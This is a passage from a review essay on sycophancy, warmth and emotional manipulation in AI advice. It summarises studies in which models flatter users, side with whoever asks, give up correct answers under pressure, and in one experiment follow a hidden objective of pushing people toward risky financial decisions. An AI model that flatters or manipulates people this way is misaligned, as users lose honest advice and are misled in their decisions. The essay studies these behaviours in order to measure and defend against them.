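Affective and cognitive trust are hard to separate in practice. People who rated an agent highly on one usually rated it highly on the other (r = 0.78). In a later test, 44 people read two conversations in which a lonely user asked an AI assistant for advice. ChatGPT had written one assistant's replies to inspire affective trust and the other's to lack that quality. The warmer assistant scored 0.95 points higher on the seven-point affective scale and 0.80 points higher on the cognitive scale. Warmth made the assistant seem more competent, although good advice for a lonely person may have to be warm.

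Shang and colleagues separately varied an AI assistant's warmth and competence in conversations about a Wi-Fi fault and a personal conflict, which 168 people read. When the assistant seemed competent, its warmth had little effect on overall trust, but when it seemed incompetent, warmth raised trust considerably. Participants only read the conversations and did not have to act on any advice. If the pattern holds in real use, warmth increases trust most in systems that people have good reason to distrust.

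### Flattery in personal advice

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user. Researchers first studied it mainly as agreement with a user's stated claims, such as a false answer to a factual question. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies a broader kind, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image. A model can do this while disagreeing with what the user says, as when it answers "I think I did something wrong" with "No, you did what was right for you".

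To measure how common this is, the researchers gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. They chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The forum's verdict is only one group's opinion, but the models usually had no information that its members lacked.

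Two experiments tested how such replies affect people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read an AI reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much the average ratings of people who received sycophantic replies differed from those of people who did not.

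| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the AI's competence and reliability | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in the AI's morality | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the AI again for similar questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

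People thus trusted the AI more when its advice was more one-sided. However, the other group talked to an AI that criticised them, so the differences may be partly due to the criticism. The researchers also chose ambiguous conflicts for the live conversations, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. They also measured what people intended to do, not what they did.

Participants also wrote down their impressions of the AI. About 7% of those who received sycophantic replies described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who received critical ones, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.18). The analysis was exploratory and missed anyone who thought the AI was objective but did not write it. Still, if flattery had raised trust by making the AI seem more impartial, such comments should have been more common after sycophantic replies. Flattery apparently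 did not reduce perceived objectivity, which gives machine advice much of its appeal, but perceived objectivity does not seem to explain the extra trust.

The experiments do not show that feelings caused the change in people's judgements. In the imagined conflicts, a friendly, intimate style had no effect on how right people thought they were. Cheng and colleagues also found that the sycophantic AI encouraged people to consider the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the critical AI. Participants may have become surer of themselves partly because they heard only one side, as people do when an explanation gives only the evidence for a recommendation.

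### Feeling understood over three weeks

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) measured feelings and compared flattery with neutral replies in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 adults in the United States to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters in which they were considering something unwise or had already done it, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

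Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their AI and from close friends and family. The gap in favour of friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate factor. Feeling understood by the AI accounted for 59% of the difference between groups, finding the conversations helpful for 48%, and positive mood for 34%. These shares overlap, so they total more than 100%. Increased certainty did not account for the difference.

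This is better evidence of emotional influence than the earlier experiments provide. But the researchers randomly assigned the AI, not the feeling of being understood, so something else that accompanied the feeling could have caused the shift. The shift was also small, and three weeks is too short to show whether it would grow.

Of the measures taken after each conversation, only feeling understood by the AI rose over the three weeks, although the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations. But participants who used the sycophantic AI felt no better understood by other people than those who used the neutral AI, and they were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7).

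Another experiment by the same researchers makes the findings about conflicts less alarming. Among 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral AI did. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but this result supports the suspicion that criticism produced part of the effect they found.

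People may choose flattery even after trying the alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to all three kinds of AI, without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Their usual reasons were that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging AI more often said its advice was the most objective, so some people can apparently tell objective advice from advice that feels good when they can compare the two.

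### Approval and accuracy

If people rate agreeable replies more highly, a company that trains or selects models by user ratings may end up with less reliable models. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions.

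All four versions answered about 53–54% of a set of general knowledge questions correctly when nobody pressed them. The researchers then asked other questions and had a simulated user argue repeatedly for a wrong answer. They also gave each version pairs of posts that described the same dispute from opposite sides.

| Version | Correct after pressure | Took both sides' part in the same dispute |
|---|---|---|
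| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The second measure is useful because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of who was at fault. If a model tells each person in a dispute that they did nothing wrong, its answer is based on who is asking.

Two hundred people each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of several versions of an AI model. They rated the accuracy-first version at 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. They also trusted the accuracy-first version less than the version without special instructions (3.73 compared with 4.26). But neither sycophantic version was rated significantly higher than the version without special instructions, so extra flattery may bring little benefit when a model is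 already agreeable.

The ratings and the accuracy scores come from different tasks, so the study does not show that people preferred wrong answers. People may also have rated the accuracy-first version lower because of its tone, which the researchers did not vary separately from how often it disagreed. If tone was the cause, designers could make an accurate system more likeable without making it agree more. Sycophancy does little harm when the user can do the task well without help. In a second experiment, 198 people revised emails using feedback from one of the versions, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

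### Whether emotional wording persuades

Two studies suggest that AI does not persuade people mainly through their feelings. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that the emotional content of persuasive messages had no significant effect on how well they worked. The language models expressed more conviction and hedged less than the human persuaders, which may have helped them. According to *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), language models rely mostly on logic and evidence in everyday conversations, while people more often use emotion, personal testimony and social pressure. Models and people gave compliments about equally often, however.

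Experiments that change the emotion in an argument while keeping its meaning test the effect of emotion more directly. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) reports that the strength of the emotion made no difference to more than half of people's judgements. In the rest, emotion made arguments more convincing more often than it made them less convincing. Emotional wording can therefore backfire, but these results give little reason to think that it generally persuades less than plain reasoning.

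An emotional argument may also do harm without being very persuasive. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), language models rewrote faulty arguments to make them more emotional. Readers found the new versions only slightly more convincing, but were 5.5% less accurate at telling whether they contained a fallacy than with the originals. Readers also often failed to notice the emotion the model had tried to express. Warning people about emotional language might not help if they do not notice it.

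### What an explanation could tell the reader

Dana might want an explanation of the chatbot's reply to answer any of three questions:

- Why did the model produce these words?
- Which tactic do the words use?
- What did the words do to me?

Standard XAI methods explain only why the model produced its output. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all relate the output to the input, and Miller's formal definition of a contrastive explanation covers only the model's own variables. None of these includes the reader's beliefs or feelings.

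A more complete account of the computation would not remove this limit. Suppose researchers could give Dana a perfectly faithful account. It might show that her anxious wording led the model to treat her message as a request for comfort, that training had made warm replies to such requests more likely, and that the model would have advised her to call her sister if she had asked a neutral question. This would be valuable to Dana because she would see that the praise depended on how she had asked, not on whether she had behaved well.

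She would still not know how the reply had affected her. Another woman could send the same message, receive the same reply and apologise to her sister anyway. The account of the computation would be identical for both, so it could not explain why the reply changed one's mind and not the other's. The difference depends on what each woman already believed, how she felt, and how much she wanted permission not to apologise.

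If a model could predict its reader's reaction, a full account would include that prediction, but only evidence about Dana would show whether it was right. Experiments such as those by Cheng and colleagues provide evidence about people in general, because researchers can compare groups who received different replies. Nobody can observe what Dana would have decided after a different reply. An interface could ask her before and after the conversation how wrong she thinks she was and show her the difference, although simply describing the quarrel might also have changed her mind.

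An explanation of how a chatbot produced its answer can weaken the answer's emotional effect on the user, even though the explanation doesn't describe that effect. Dana could get a rough explanation herself by describing the dinner again from her sister's point of view. If the chatbot then praised her sister's courage, Dana would have good reason to discount its praise of hers.

### Looking inside the model

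Some interpretability researchers, who study models' internal calculations, have looked for the causes of sycophancy. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) describes a method of prompting a model to state its assumptions about the user. On questions that tend to produce social sycophancy, the most common two-word phrase in these assumptions was "seeking validation".

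A model's statements about itself may be inaccurate, so the researchers also trained probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a property from a model's internal values. They used the probes to find values associated with the stated assumptions, and could adjust how sycophantic the model was by altering those values. This is some evidence that the assumptions help cause the sycophancy. The researchers also found that people expect more objective and informative answers from AI than from other people. A model trained on human conversation may therefore comfort someone who wanted an assessment.

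If a chatbot displayed "I assumed you wanted reassurance", Dana could correct that assumption. She would learn why the model had praised her and might guess its tactic, but she would not learn whether the praise had worked.

According to *Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how emotionally worded prompts affect small language models, Anthropic has reported finding patterns inside its Claude models that correspond to valence and arousal. Such patterns might one day help a monitor detect when a model is producing an emotional reply. However, they would describe how the model processes emotion, not how readers respond, and a reader may find a cheerful reply irritating.

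### Labels for manipulative tactics

Smith and colleagues built an interface, DISARM, that tells people which manipulative tactic a chatbot's reply uses. They tested it on 488 people who asked for advice from a chatbot with a hidden, harmful objective, such as pushing someone toward risky decisions when they asked about managing money. After the chatbot's third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase, an explanation of how it might affect them, and the objective it might serve.

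| Average rating | Without DISARM | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Shift toward the belief the chatbot promoted (scale of 0–100) | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Trust in its good intentions (out of 7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| How biased its advice seemed (out of 7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |

The shift in belief was 78% smaller with the interface. People's intention to act on the advice also fell, but by less than their trust in the chatbot's intentions, which is another sign that trust and reliance can change by different amounts. Even with the tags in view, people challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5% of their messages, and in about 40% they continued the conversation without resisting.

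The experiment does not show which part of the interface helped. A single warning that the chatbot could be manipulative might have had much of the same effect. Also, every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the results do not show whether the interface would make people reject good advice from an honest one. To find out, researchers would have to measure underreliance as well as overreliance.

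The tags depended on information that an ordinary user would not have. The researchers instructed the chatbot to choose a tactic before it wrote each reply, and the interface took the tactic from that plan. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text of 100 replies, they agreed with each other only moderately. A language model given the same task agreed with them barely more than chance. Whether "that took real courage" is manipulation or sincere encouragement may depend on an objective that the words do not reveal. A working version of DISARM would therefore need a much better classifier or reliable access to what the model was doing.

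### Separate rules in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 deals with manipulation, automation bias and explanation in separate articles. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to help the people who oversee them stay aware of automation bias. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, including the system's role in the decision but not any emotional effect it had. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems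 to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 14 does not yet apply. Article 86 is in a different chapter and was originally due to apply from August 2026, but it depends on the rules that define a high-risk system, so it is unclear whether people can use it yet. A chatbot that flatters people about their family quarrels would probably not count as high-risk, and the ban would cover it only if someone could show both a manipulative technique and significant harm.
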